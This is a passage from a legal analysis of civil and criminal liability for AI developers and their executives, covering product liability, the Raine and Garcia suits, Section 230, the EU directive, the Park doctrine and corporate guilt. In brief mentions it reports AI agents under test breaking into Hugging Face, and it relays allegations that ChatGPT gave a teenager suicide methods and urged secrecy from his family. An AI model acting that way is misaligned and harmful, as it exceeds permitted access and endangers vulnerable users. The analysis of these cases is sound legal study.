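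Lawyers call product liability strict, which is accurate for a manufacturing defect such as a cracked bottle, because the maker must pay no matter how careful it was. The term is less accurate for designs and warnings, where liability depends on whether the risk was foreseeable. Deciding that involves much of the question of what the company should have known.

The law is more favorable to plaintiffs in California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending. A jury there can find a design defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. It can also find a defect if the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury and the company fails to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A company can be liable for failing to warn of a risk that the best scientific knowledge of the time could have revealed, even if a reasonable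 company might have missed it.

The militia's victims would have to rely on a design defect. A warning would not have protected them, since the officer knew the lists were dangerous and wanted them for that reason. Warnings are more useful when the user is also the victim, or when a parent who reads one might step in.

### Warning people after the sale

A company may learn of a danger only after it has sold the product. Section 10 of the Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to warn at that point if a reasonable person in its position would have issued a warning. That test is met if (1) the seller "knows or reasonably should know" that the product poses a substantial risk of harm; (2) the people who need the warning can be identified and are probably unaware of the risk; (3) the seller can get the warning to them, and they can act on it; and (4) the risk is great enough to justify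 the burden of warning them.

This wording sounds like the test for military commanders in Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute, but it requires less investigation. According to the commentary to section 10, constantly monitoring products in use is usually too burdensome to require. A seller may have to investigate if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a new risk, especially a great one. Makers of prescription drugs have a heavier duty to keep looking for risks. The general rule is much closer to the one in the Čelebići case, under which a superior must respond to alarming information but does not commit a crime merely by failing to collect it.

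The seller also needs different knowledge. It need only know of a risk from the product, so a report that several dozen unidentified accounts had used the model to select civilians for attack would probably be enough. The kind of risk still matters, as a federal judge noted in a suit against OpenAI. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after hundreds of hours of conversation with ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the suit over his death dismissed or paused because of a parallel state case over his mother's. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, reasoning that failure to warn depends on the specific risks known to the defendant, which may differ between suicide and violence against other people. The Yugoslavia tribunal reasoned similarly when it held that reports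 of beatings did not give a prison commander reason to know of torture.

The other conditions in section 10 fit cars better than AI models. A carmaker can write to the registered owners. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no list of the people who downloaded it, and the dangerous users would ignore a warning. The developer has no relationship with the militia's victims, although the officer's requests contain their names and addresses. The Restatement also does not generally require a seller to recall a product unless the government orders it to. The developer of a hosted model would have trouble relying on that rule, because it supplies the model again each time it answers a request. A plaintiff could argue that the company was still distributing a product it knew to be defective.

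### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability applies only if the model is a product. The Restatement defines products as tangible personal property and other things that people distribute and use in a similar way, but not services. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia when they picked and ate poisonous mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in the book. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product.

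A general-purpose model writes text, as an encyclopedia author does, but people also use it as a tool. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian doubts that courts will extend strict product liability to such models, because courts have typically viewed software as a service.

The first important ruling on whether an AI chatbot app is a product mostly favored the plaintiff. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. She sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters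 expressed. She also let Garcia proceed with a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, which may matter to any developer whose model is used in another company's app.

Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she assumed Garcia's allegations were true. No jury tested them. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that the parties settled and that Character.AI announced in October 2026 that it had entered bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer. The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's opinion, which other courts may follow or ignore.

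Ethan Schulman, a state judge in San Francisco, now faces the same question in 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argue that design choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are product defects. In 2023, two judges split on a similar question in suits over teenagers' addiction to social media. A California state judge held that the platforms were not products. A federal judge in the same state considered each feature separately, so weak parental controls could be a defect even if the platform as a whole was not a product. Both judges let negligence claims go ahead, which suggests that the families could lose the argument that ChatGPT is a product and still win their cases.

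Congress could settle the matter. The AI LEAD Act, a bill two senators introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. More recently, senators from both parties have called for holding the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

A court that accepted Conway's reasoning would still have to decide how far to apply it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan identifies open-source release and a company's internal use of its own models among the areas where product liability has limited scope. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face are an example of internal use, because OpenAI was testing them and had not sold them to anybody.

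### *Raine* and the misuse defence

One of the San Francisco suits concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), claims defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The parents allege that ChatGPT gave Adam detailed information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see signs of his plans, and offered to draft a suicide note.

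The parents attribute these conversations to features that OpenAI chose, including a memory that stored personal details and a tendency to agree with the user, rather than to a malfunction. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline without stopping it, and that Altman bypassed safety procedures to launch the GPT-4o model sooner. The claim about Altman is the closest to command responsibility, because the parents blame an executive for a decision he could have made differently. But it concerns his own decision about a product, and the family does not have to prove that any employee committed a crime.

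OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to any harm. It cited its terms, which barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and barred everyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

The terms of use are a weak defence against the design claims. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that writes a rule against using its chatbot for self-harm has evidently foreseen that someone may do so. The hundred messages are better evidence for the defence, since they suggest the design included a safeguard that often worked as intended. A jury would have to weigh them against the other things ChatGPT allegedly said. A user's comparative fault can also reduce damages without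 defeating the claim, though jurors may be reluctant to assign much fault to a boy of 16.

No jury has decided these questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a judge joined Adam's case with 12 others at the end of January 2026. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, and whether ChatGPT was a product remained a central dispute.

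In the militia example, the developer would have a much stronger case for calling the officer's conduct misuse, since he broke the rules in order to kill people. But foreseeability would again be a problem for the developer. If its own testers had produced lists of an ethnic group's addresses before release, it would struggle to argue that such a request was unforeseeable. The families would not need to show that the developer had foreseen this particular officer or massacre.

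### The price of a safer model

The families would also have to describe a safer design, at least in states that follow the Restatement. They might propose that the model refuse to combine ethnicity with home addresses, or that a second program check such requests and pass doubtful ones to a person. Both are technically simple for a hosted model. The developer of an open-weight model could train it to refuse, but whoever downloads it may be able to train the refusal away.

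A safer design also hinders lawful users. Aid agencies, public health researchers and election campaigns all have reasons to find out where members of an ethnic group live. If the model refused a thousand of these users for each militia it stopped, a jury might still prefer the safer design, given what the militia did. A jury would be less likely to prefer a design that refused every request involving an address. A general-purpose model involves thousands of such trade-offs, and the lawsuit is likely to focus on the one that went wrong.

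Gun makers have usually defeated claims of this kind. American courts have mostly refused to call a gun defective just because a criminal shot someone with it, since a gun that fires accurately is working properly. A developer could make the same argument about a model that compiles an accurate list. The comparison is weak, because a gun works the same way for a murderer and a sportsman, whereas a developer can train its model to respond differently to suspicious requests. Developers already do this, which makes it harder for them to argue that no alternative design exists.

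### Whether the killers break the chain of causation

A defendant may accept that its product was defective and still argue that a criminal's free choice was the real cause of the harm. Lawyers call such a choice a superseding cause. American courts have long treated suicide as a superseding cause too, with exceptions such as when the defendant's conduct produced the mental condition that led to it.

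However, a third party's crime does not always break the chain of causation. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent partly because it made such a crime likely. A locksmith who sells a lock that any burglar can open, for example, cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar. Similarly, a developer that leaves out a filter meant to stop killers from finding their victims should not avoid liability because the person who found the victims was a killer.

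OpenAI has made a narrower argument in a Florida suit, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. This argument has force against a claim that OpenAI should have reported him, but it is weaker against a claim about ChatGPT's design, because a manufacturer need only foresee the general kind of harm.

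The plaintiff must still show that the defect caused the harm. In California, as Ayanian notes, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in causing it. The militia might have used another company's model. If a safer design would have had only a one-in-three chance of preventing the killings, the families would not meet even the civil standard of proof. Readily available substitutes therefore help a developer almost as much here as they would at the ICC.

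### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. American technology companies have long relied on it, and it has protected social networks from most suits over their users' posts. It does not protect a company for information the company is even partly responsible for creating, and a chatbot's answers are not simply something a user wrote.

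A developer could reply that a model only rearranges what its training data and its users supply. This argument has a little more force in the militia example than in *Raine*, because the officer himself provided the voter rolls and phone records. But the model worked out who belonged to the ethnic group and sorted them by village, which made the data useful to killers. Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a feature that displayed a user's speed, which had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. The parents' claim did not depend on anything anyone had posted. Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions.

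The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the United States, is a less predictable defence. Character.AI relied on it in *Garcia*. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but at that early stage she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Her reluctance is understandable, but it may not last, because people read a model's answers for the ideas in them, and the right to receive ideas does not obviously depend on who or what composed them.

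It would not follow that every answer had constitutional protection. In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland after following instructions in the book *Hit Man*. A federal appeals court held in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) that the First Amendment did not bar the victims' families from suing the publisher for aiding the murders. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. A developer would not concede that, so the case shows only that instructions for murder can lose their protection when the publisher intends criminals to use them. A list of a village's inhabitants that a machine produced on request expresses no view, so it seems further than the book from the ideas that the First Amendment exists to protect.

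### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly makes software a product, and its recitals include AI systems and software used over the internet. The EU adopted the directive in 2024 to replace one from 1985, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Information as such is still not a product. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone developed or supplied it in the course of a commercial activity. A large company that gives away a model's weights to win customers for its other services could struggle to use that exemption.

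Victims do not have to prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider its reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after release, and the needs of its intended users. They normally assess the product as it was when it went on the market, but if the maker keeps control over it, for example because it can supply updates, they assess it as it was when that control ended. The developer of a hosted model therefore cannot defend today's version by showing that it met the standards of two years ago.

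Control increases liability under command responsibility, as it does under the directive. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up that control and can no longer be the superior of anyone who uses them. Under the directive, however, it is still liable for the model as it was on the day of release, if it released the model commercially.

The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. In technically complex cases, a victim who would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link may need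 to show only that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the company must pay the victim in full, though it may try to recover some of the money from the third party. For example, a maker whose weak security lets a hacker in cannot deduct the hacker's share. This rule would help the victims of a militia or a fraudster, but only after they had proved that the model was defective. The recitals count some misuse as foreseeable use, but their examples are a distracted worker's lapses and children's behaviour. A developer would argue that nobody is entitled to expect a general-purpose tool to resist a determined murderer. European courts have not yet had the chance to rule on this.

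Knowledge still matters under the directive when a company raises a particular defence. The company is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge, while it controlled the product, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in the old directive and held that this means the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the company or its industry knew. This is a very demanding "should have known" standard. Member states may remove the defence for some products, making companies liable even for undiscoverable defects.

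The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. Someone who lost a job because of a biased model, or a business that lost money to AI-assisted fraud, would have to sue under national law and normally prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

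### Ramakrishnan and Weil on the right standard

Scholars disagree about whether the law should move closer to negligence or to true strict liability. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, with courts treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Someone who cracks a neighbour's wall by blasting must pay for the damage even if he took every sensible precaution. Under negligence, the victim has to identify something specific the developer should have done, which may be impossible when nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe. A developer that had to pay regardless would have a reason to look for new precautions itself, or to hold a model back.

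Weil also worries about disasters so large that no company or insurer could pay for them. He would allow punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a company can run out of money well before it causes a disaster of that size, although Dupré reports that the company blamed a combination of legal, regulatory and operational pressures.

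Civil law comes closest to Article 28(b) in punitive damages, which a plaintiff in California can obtain if the defendant acted with "conscious disregard" for other people's safety. To obtain them from a company, the plaintiff must also show that a senior figure took part in the conduct, authorised it or approved it. A developer that should have known of a defect but didn't would pay only ordinary damages.

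Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, though with reservations. He considers it flexible enough for models that can do almost anything, and argues that it takes better account of benefits the developer does not capture. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to society, its developer keeps $1 billion of this as profit, and criminals use the model to do $2 billion of damage that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society is $8 billion better off. A developer liable for the damage would lose $1 billion and might not release the model, whereas under negligence it would pay nothing and release it.

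That is a good argument against making developers pay for every crime, but it leaves the victims to bear $2 billion of losses so that others can benefit. A supporter of strict liability could answer that the developer should raise its prices, and that if the wider benefits are so large, the government should subsidise the model. This seems fairer in principle, but it assumes that governments would pay the subsidy and could measure benefits spread across millions of people.

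Weil's proposal also faces a doctrinal difficulty. An activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care and is not in common use. Using a chatbot is very common, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a court could decide either way depending on whether it looked at the training or the use.

Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove in one respect. If a model's behavior closely resembled an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. The break-in at Hugging Face would be an easy case. The militia's lists are a harder one because the model did what its user asked, although a human clerk who knowingly did the same would be an accomplice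 to murder.

Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, when everyone else depends on them to do so. A "should have known" standard partly remedies this, since a company that avoids an obvious test cannot plead ignorance. But developers still have some incentive not to test, because a test that finds a problem creates a document plaintiffs' lawyers can use, and without it the lawyers must prove what the test would have found. For this reason, among others, he concludes that governments or independent experts should check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

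The choice of standard often makes no difference. If the developer's testers had found that the model would make the militia's lists, and a cheap filter would have stopped it, the developer would be liable under either rule, provided that the filter would probably have prevented the killings. The same is true if the developer never ran a test that any competent company would have run, because "should have known" is enough for negligence. Under Čelebići, a superior who was ignorant for the same reason would not have been liable.

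If nobody could have discovered the danger, the developer would not be liable under negligence or, where the EU's defence applies, under EU law, but would still be liable under Weil's rule. New Jersey's highest court took a similar approach in 1982, when it refused to let asbestos makers argue that the dangers of their product had been unknowable, but two years later it largely confined that ruling to asbestos.

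More commonly, a developer knows that some criminals will get past its safeguards, has installed the best ones it reasonably could, and releases the model because it is useful to everyone else. Since this developer already knows of the risk, there is no need to ask what it should have known. Under negligence, the developer owes the militia's victims nothing because it took reasonable care, but under Weil's rule it would have to pay them if the court also found that the model had caused their deaths.

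## Criminal liability of executives who fail to prevent an offence

When a developer loses a civil suit, the company usually pays, so its executives may lose nothing of their own. But under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American criminal law, an executive is guilty of a narrow range of regulatory offences if he had the power to prevent them and did not. The doctrine is the closest counterpart to command responsibility in American law, because it also punishes someone in authority for failing to stop what other people did. The Supreme Court established it in two cases about food and drugs.

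### A drug seller and a supermarket president

Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs, a misdemeanour under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The jurors could not agree on a verdict for the company. They convicted Dotterweich even though nobody had shown that he knew of the shipments.

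In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Dotterweich's conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that Congress had put the risk on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger", even if they were innocent, because they can find out about the goods and the public cannot. He left it to prosecutors, judges and juries to decide which employees stood in that relation. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt was personal and that if Congress wanted to punish officers who knew nothing, it should have said so clearly.

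The second defendant, John Park, was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse in late 1971 and still found some in March 1972. Acme pleaded guilty to holding food in these conditions. Park went to trial and testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates", and that after the FDA wrote to him about Baltimore he had checked that a vice-president was dealing with it. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

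In *United States v. Park* (1975), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an executive's conviction. They held that a prosecutor must show that the executive's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so, but need not show that he knew about it. Under *Park*, an executive has a duty to look for violations and, above all, to set up measures to prevent them. The Čelebići judges refused to enforce a duty of this kind through the criminal law.

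An executive can defend himself by producing evidence that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. The prosecutor must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not. The justices observed that even if no president of Acme could control daily conditions in its 874 shops, he might still be able to deal with elementary hygiene in its 16 warehouses. An AI executive could likewise say that nobody can supervise 100 million accounts, but he can probably make sure that someone reads the most alarming flags.

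The 1970 letter about Philadelphia also counted against Park. His knowledge was not an element of the offence, but he had argued that he was entitled to rely on his subordinates. The letter gave him reason to doubt them, since largely the same people handled sanitation at both warehouses. An AI executive who knew that his reviewers had missed one murderous customer would have similar trouble arguing that he was entitled to rely on them to catch another.

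### Prison for two egg producers

Dotterweich and Park were not sent to prison, but Jack DeCoster and his son Peter were. Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006 some tests of the hens and barns were positive for salmonella, and positive results became more frequent. Before July 2010 the company tested its eggs only once. The authorities estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill that year. FDA inspectors found rodents in the barns and manure piled to the rafters of one building.

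The DeCosters pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. The government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge still sentenced each of them to a $100,000 fine and three months in prison. They appealed, arguing that the Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids imprisonment for an offence based on a person's position rather than on anything he did or knew.

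In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the three Eighth Circuit judges each took a different view of the DeCosters' three-month prison sentences. The main opinion upheld the sentences because the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not simply for their employees' acts. The trial judge had found that they "knew or should have known" of the risks and of the measures they ought to have taken. The opinion added that three months was a short sentence and that a misdemeanour conviction would not gravely damage their reputations. The claim about reputation is doubtful, since both men had been publicly linked to 56,000 illnesses. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result, but only because the DeCosters had been negligent. He thought *Park* requires negligence, as Justice Potter Stewart had said in his dissent in that case. Judge Arlen Beam would have set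 the prison sentences aside because nobody had proved that either man had a guilty mind.

The DeCosters' lawyers, Dornan, Keisler and colleagues (2016), took the objection further in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. They told the Supreme Court that the only link *Park* requires between an executive and the crime is his place in the chain of command. They argued that courts had long tolerated such offences because the penalty was a fine, which made the proceedings civil in substance.

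Gruender's answer is good if negligence is part of the offence. But the DeCosters had not pleaded guilty to negligence. The trial judge found it at sentencing, on the balance of probabilities. If prison is fair only because the defendant was negligent, a jury should normally have to find negligence beyond reasonable doubt. The DeCosters could not easily argue this, because they had agreed to let the judge find the facts. The Supreme Court declined the petition on 22 May 2017 (Thomas, 2017, *The Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Park Doctrine Case*), which left the sentences in place without settling the constitutional question nationally.

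### *Park* and Article 28

The table compares the *Park* doctrine with Article 28 of the Rome Statute.

| Element | *Park* | Article 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Authority within the company over the conditions that broke the law | Effective control over the subordinates who committed the crime |
| Knowledge | None required, though some judges require negligence | Military commanders: knew or should have known. Other superiors: knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |
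| Failure | Did not prevent the violation or promptly correct it, despite having the power to | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes or report them |
| Causation | The failure to use his authority is a sufficient link | The crimes must apparently result from his failure to exercise control, but judges disagree about how closely |
| Penalty | Usually up to a year in prison and a $100,000 fine; up to three years for a repeat offence or one with intent to defraud | Up to 30 years in prison, or life in extremely grave cases |

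*Park* is harsher than Article 28(b) on an executive who did not know about the offence. If the unread flag on the militia's account were evidence of a regulatory offence by the company, the executive could be guilty under *Park* because he had the power to have someone read the flag, but he would almost certainly not be guilty under Article 28(b).

Under *Park*, the prosecutor also does not have to prove that a subordinate was guilty. Acme broke the law by keeping food where rodents could reach it, whatever its warehouse staff intended. Article 28 requires a subordinate's crime, so an executive whose reviewers had merely been careless would not be liable under it.

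In other respects *Park* is much narrower. It applies to regulatory offences, for which first offenders usually face light penalties. The company must also have committed the violation itself, as Acme did, so nothing in *Park* would make a developer's executive guilty of the militia's murders.

### Whether any AI law creates the offence

An AI executive can be convicted under *Park* only if a statute makes what his company did an offence. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices, which can include software that diagnoses disease, so an executive could be prosecuted if his company sold a diagnostic model that broke the Act's rules. A general-purpose model that lists a village's inhabitants is not a medical device, so the Act's device rules would not apply to it.

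The best-known AI laws in force in 2026 do not make executives criminally liable for failing to prevent an offence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Developers that fail to do so face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but their executives do not face prison. The European Union's AI Act also relies mainly on fines against businesses.

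When Britain's regulator demands information from a company under the Online Safety Act, which covers some chatbots, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. That manager commits an offence by failing to take all reasonable steps to stop the company from breaking certain rules about its answer. The duty concerns honest dealing with the regulator and does not make the manager liable for users' crimes.

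Italy has proposed a broader offence. On 10 June 2026 its government approved two draft decrees under its 2025 AI law. Piva writes in the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore* that they would punish anyone who wilfully or through gross negligence fails to prevent malfunctions. According to *AI*, noze's guide for businesses and public bodies, the offence would be in a new Article 437-bis and would concern high-risk systems, a category in the EU's AI Act that includes some systems for hiring and policing. The guide gives October 2026 as the deadline for final adoption. Decode39 describes the Italian framework as going beyond the EU's.

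Even if the government adopts the decree unchanged, the Italian offence may not cover much downstream misuse. The model in the militia example did not malfunction, since it compiled the lists that the officer asked for. A prosecutor would have to argue that a safeguard malfunctioned when it let the request through. The prosecutor would also have to show that a general-purpose model falls within the high-risk category and prove gross negligence, which is more than "should have known" normally requires.

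The United States Congress could write a more direct law. The Clean Water Act expressly lists "any responsible corporate officer" among the people who can be prosecuted under it. Suppose Congress made it an offence for a developer to offer a hosted model without having staff read flags about planned killings, and named officers in the same way. An executive who had the power to provide the staff and did not could then be guilty even if the militia never attacked anyone. His offence would be running an unsafe service, so a court would not need to decide whether he controlled the militia.

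Prosecutors might be reluctant to use such a law. The White House's *Executive Order 14294* (2025) describes criminal enforcement of regulatory offences as "disfavored" and tells agencies to consider civil enforcement when an offence requires no guilty mind. It says prosecutions should focus on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful, and *Park* defendants often did not know this. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) thought the order could lead the FDA to reconsider its approach to such cases. However, the order does not repeal the offences, and a president can withdraw it.

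### Workplace manslaughter in Australia

Some law in Australia is much tougher on executives when somebody dies. Slabe, who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences there as a policy adviser, writes that company officers can face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death at work. Their companies can face fines in the tens of millions of dollars.

In the state of Victoria, where the offence took effect in July 2020, the officer's conduct must fall far short of what a reasonable person would have done and must involve a high risk of death or serious harm, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. The conduct must also breach a safety duty that the company owed to the victim, and cause the death. The victim need not be an employee, because businesses owe some of these duties to the public.

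Victoria's offence carries a penalty close to those for international crimes, but its fault test is gross negligence, which would not be enough to convict a civilian under Article 28(b). Unlike the offence in *Park*, it requires the prosecutor to prove fault and a death, which seems reasonable given the longer sentence.

Proving the offence against the head of a large company would be difficult. Victoria's first conviction, in 2024, was of a small stone company whose director was driving a forklift when it tipped over and killed a contractor. The director received a community sentence for a lesser offence. Prosecutors did not have to trace the death through several layers of management, as they would in most cases against an AI developer. A case against a developer could also involve a customer who chose to use its system to kill.

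### Whether executives should be personally liable

The main argument for personal liability is that fines may not deter a rich company. Frankfurter quoted a congressional committee's complaint that some manufacturers treated penalties as substantially a "license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business". California can demand at most $1 million for one violation, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. Even if the law lets the developer pay an executive's fine, the executive would have to serve any prison sentence himself.

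*Park* also gives executives less reason to avoid bad news. Under Article 28(b) and the law on accessories, an executive may be safer if he never learns what a customer is doing. Under *Park* his ignorance is no defence, so he gains little by leaving flags unread and may prevent a violation by having someone read them. If the law made it an offence to release a model with a certain dangerous ability, he also could not escape liability simply by publishing the model's weights, because he would have had the power to prevent the release.

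Business groups worry that executives would become too cautious. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the National Association of Manufacturers supported the DeCosters' appeal. Their lawyers argued that executives would base decisions on fear of prison instead of good business principles, as The Gazette (2016) reported. An AI executive might refuse requests from aid agencies as well as militias, because he would risk prison himself while other people received most of the benefit. Requiring proof of negligence would reduce this problem, since he could protect himself by taking reasonable care.

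Deciding whom to punish is harder. In the militia example, researchers may have trained the model to comply too readily, a product team may have set the filter's threshold, and a manager may have cut the number of reviewers to meet a budget the chief executive had approved. Each decision might have been defensible if the others had been different. *Park* lets prosecutors charge anyone with enough authority over the violation, and Frankfurter trusted their good sense. Dornan and colleagues complained that this invites arbitrary enforcement. After a massacre, prosecutors would be under pressure to charge somebody, and they might choose the most famous executive rather than the most blameworthy one.

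The company might also set up a scapegoat by giving someone the title of head of safety but no power to delay a launch or hire reviewers. The defence of powerlessness should protect him, as lack of influence apparently protected Drosihn in the Zyklon B trial, but he would have to produce evidence against his employer.

Personal liability is easiest to justify for a definite task that one executive can control, such as ensuring that a legally required test takes place. It is much harder to justify for murders committed by a user, which depend on many people's decisions and ultimately on the user's own. If the fault lies in how those decisions combined, punishing the company for failure to prevent the offence would be fairer than punishing one employee.

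## Criminal liability of the company

Because a company has no mind of its own, a prosecutor who wants to convict it of a crime that requires knowledge or intent normally has to find a person whose state of mind legally counts as the company's. American and English law differ on whose state of mind counts, but neither includes customers, so a developer is not guilty of murder merely because a customer used its model to plan one.

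### Employees and senior managers

Under the rule of *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer", American federal courts hold a company guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved this rule in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railway whose managers had paid illegal rebates to sugar refiners. The employee need not be senior, and the company can be guilty even if it told him to obey the law. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction for a purchasing agent's part in a boycott of suppliers, even though his superiors had told him not to join it.

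English law has traditionally treated only the fault of the few people at the top, the company's "directing mind", as the company's own. In 1971 the House of Lords cleared the supermarket chain Tesco after one of its shops advertised cheap washing powder and then charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager had been careless, but he was too junior for his fault to count as Tesco's. An Act of 2023 widened the rule for economic crimes such as fraud, making a company guilty if a senior manager commits one while acting within his authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant part in running the whole business or a substantial part of it. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the wider rule to all crimes.

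Suppose a reviewer at the developer knows that the militia is planning murder but keeps its account open because the militia pays well. In an American federal court the company could be an accessory too, because reviewing accounts is his job and the company receives the fees. In England an ordinary reviewer would not be senior enough for his guilt to count as the company's, so the prosecutor would need to prove the guilt of somebody like the head of the review team. The English rule favours large companies, whose senior managers are less likely to have looked at any particular account.

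### Pooling what employees know

In a large company, no single employee might know enough to be guilty. American prosecutors have sometimes dealt with this by adding together what different employees know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Federal law required banks to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank did not report these withdrawals, and a jury convicted it on 31 counts.

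The trial judge had told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and other employees knew the other parts, the bank knew all of them. The appeal judges approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide their work into small pieces and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of what its employees know about those pieces.

An AI developer's knowledge may be scattered in the same way. A salesman might know that an account belongs to an armed group, a reviewer might have seen requests from it for people's addresses, and an analyst might have read that the group massacred villagers last year. None of them realises what the group is planning, but a court that pooled their knowledge might find that the company did. Pooling knowledge comes close to applying a "should have known" test, since the company would have known of the danger if its employees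 had talked to each other. A federal appeals court in Washington made much the same criticism in a 2010 civil fraud case, and refused to let jurors find a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge.

Courts have been even less willing to find that a company had an *intention* that none of its employees individually had. Pooling employees' knowledge therefore does little to make a company an accessory where the law requires accessories to intend the crime. It is more useful when the company has broken a duty of its own, as the bank did by not reporting the withdrawals.

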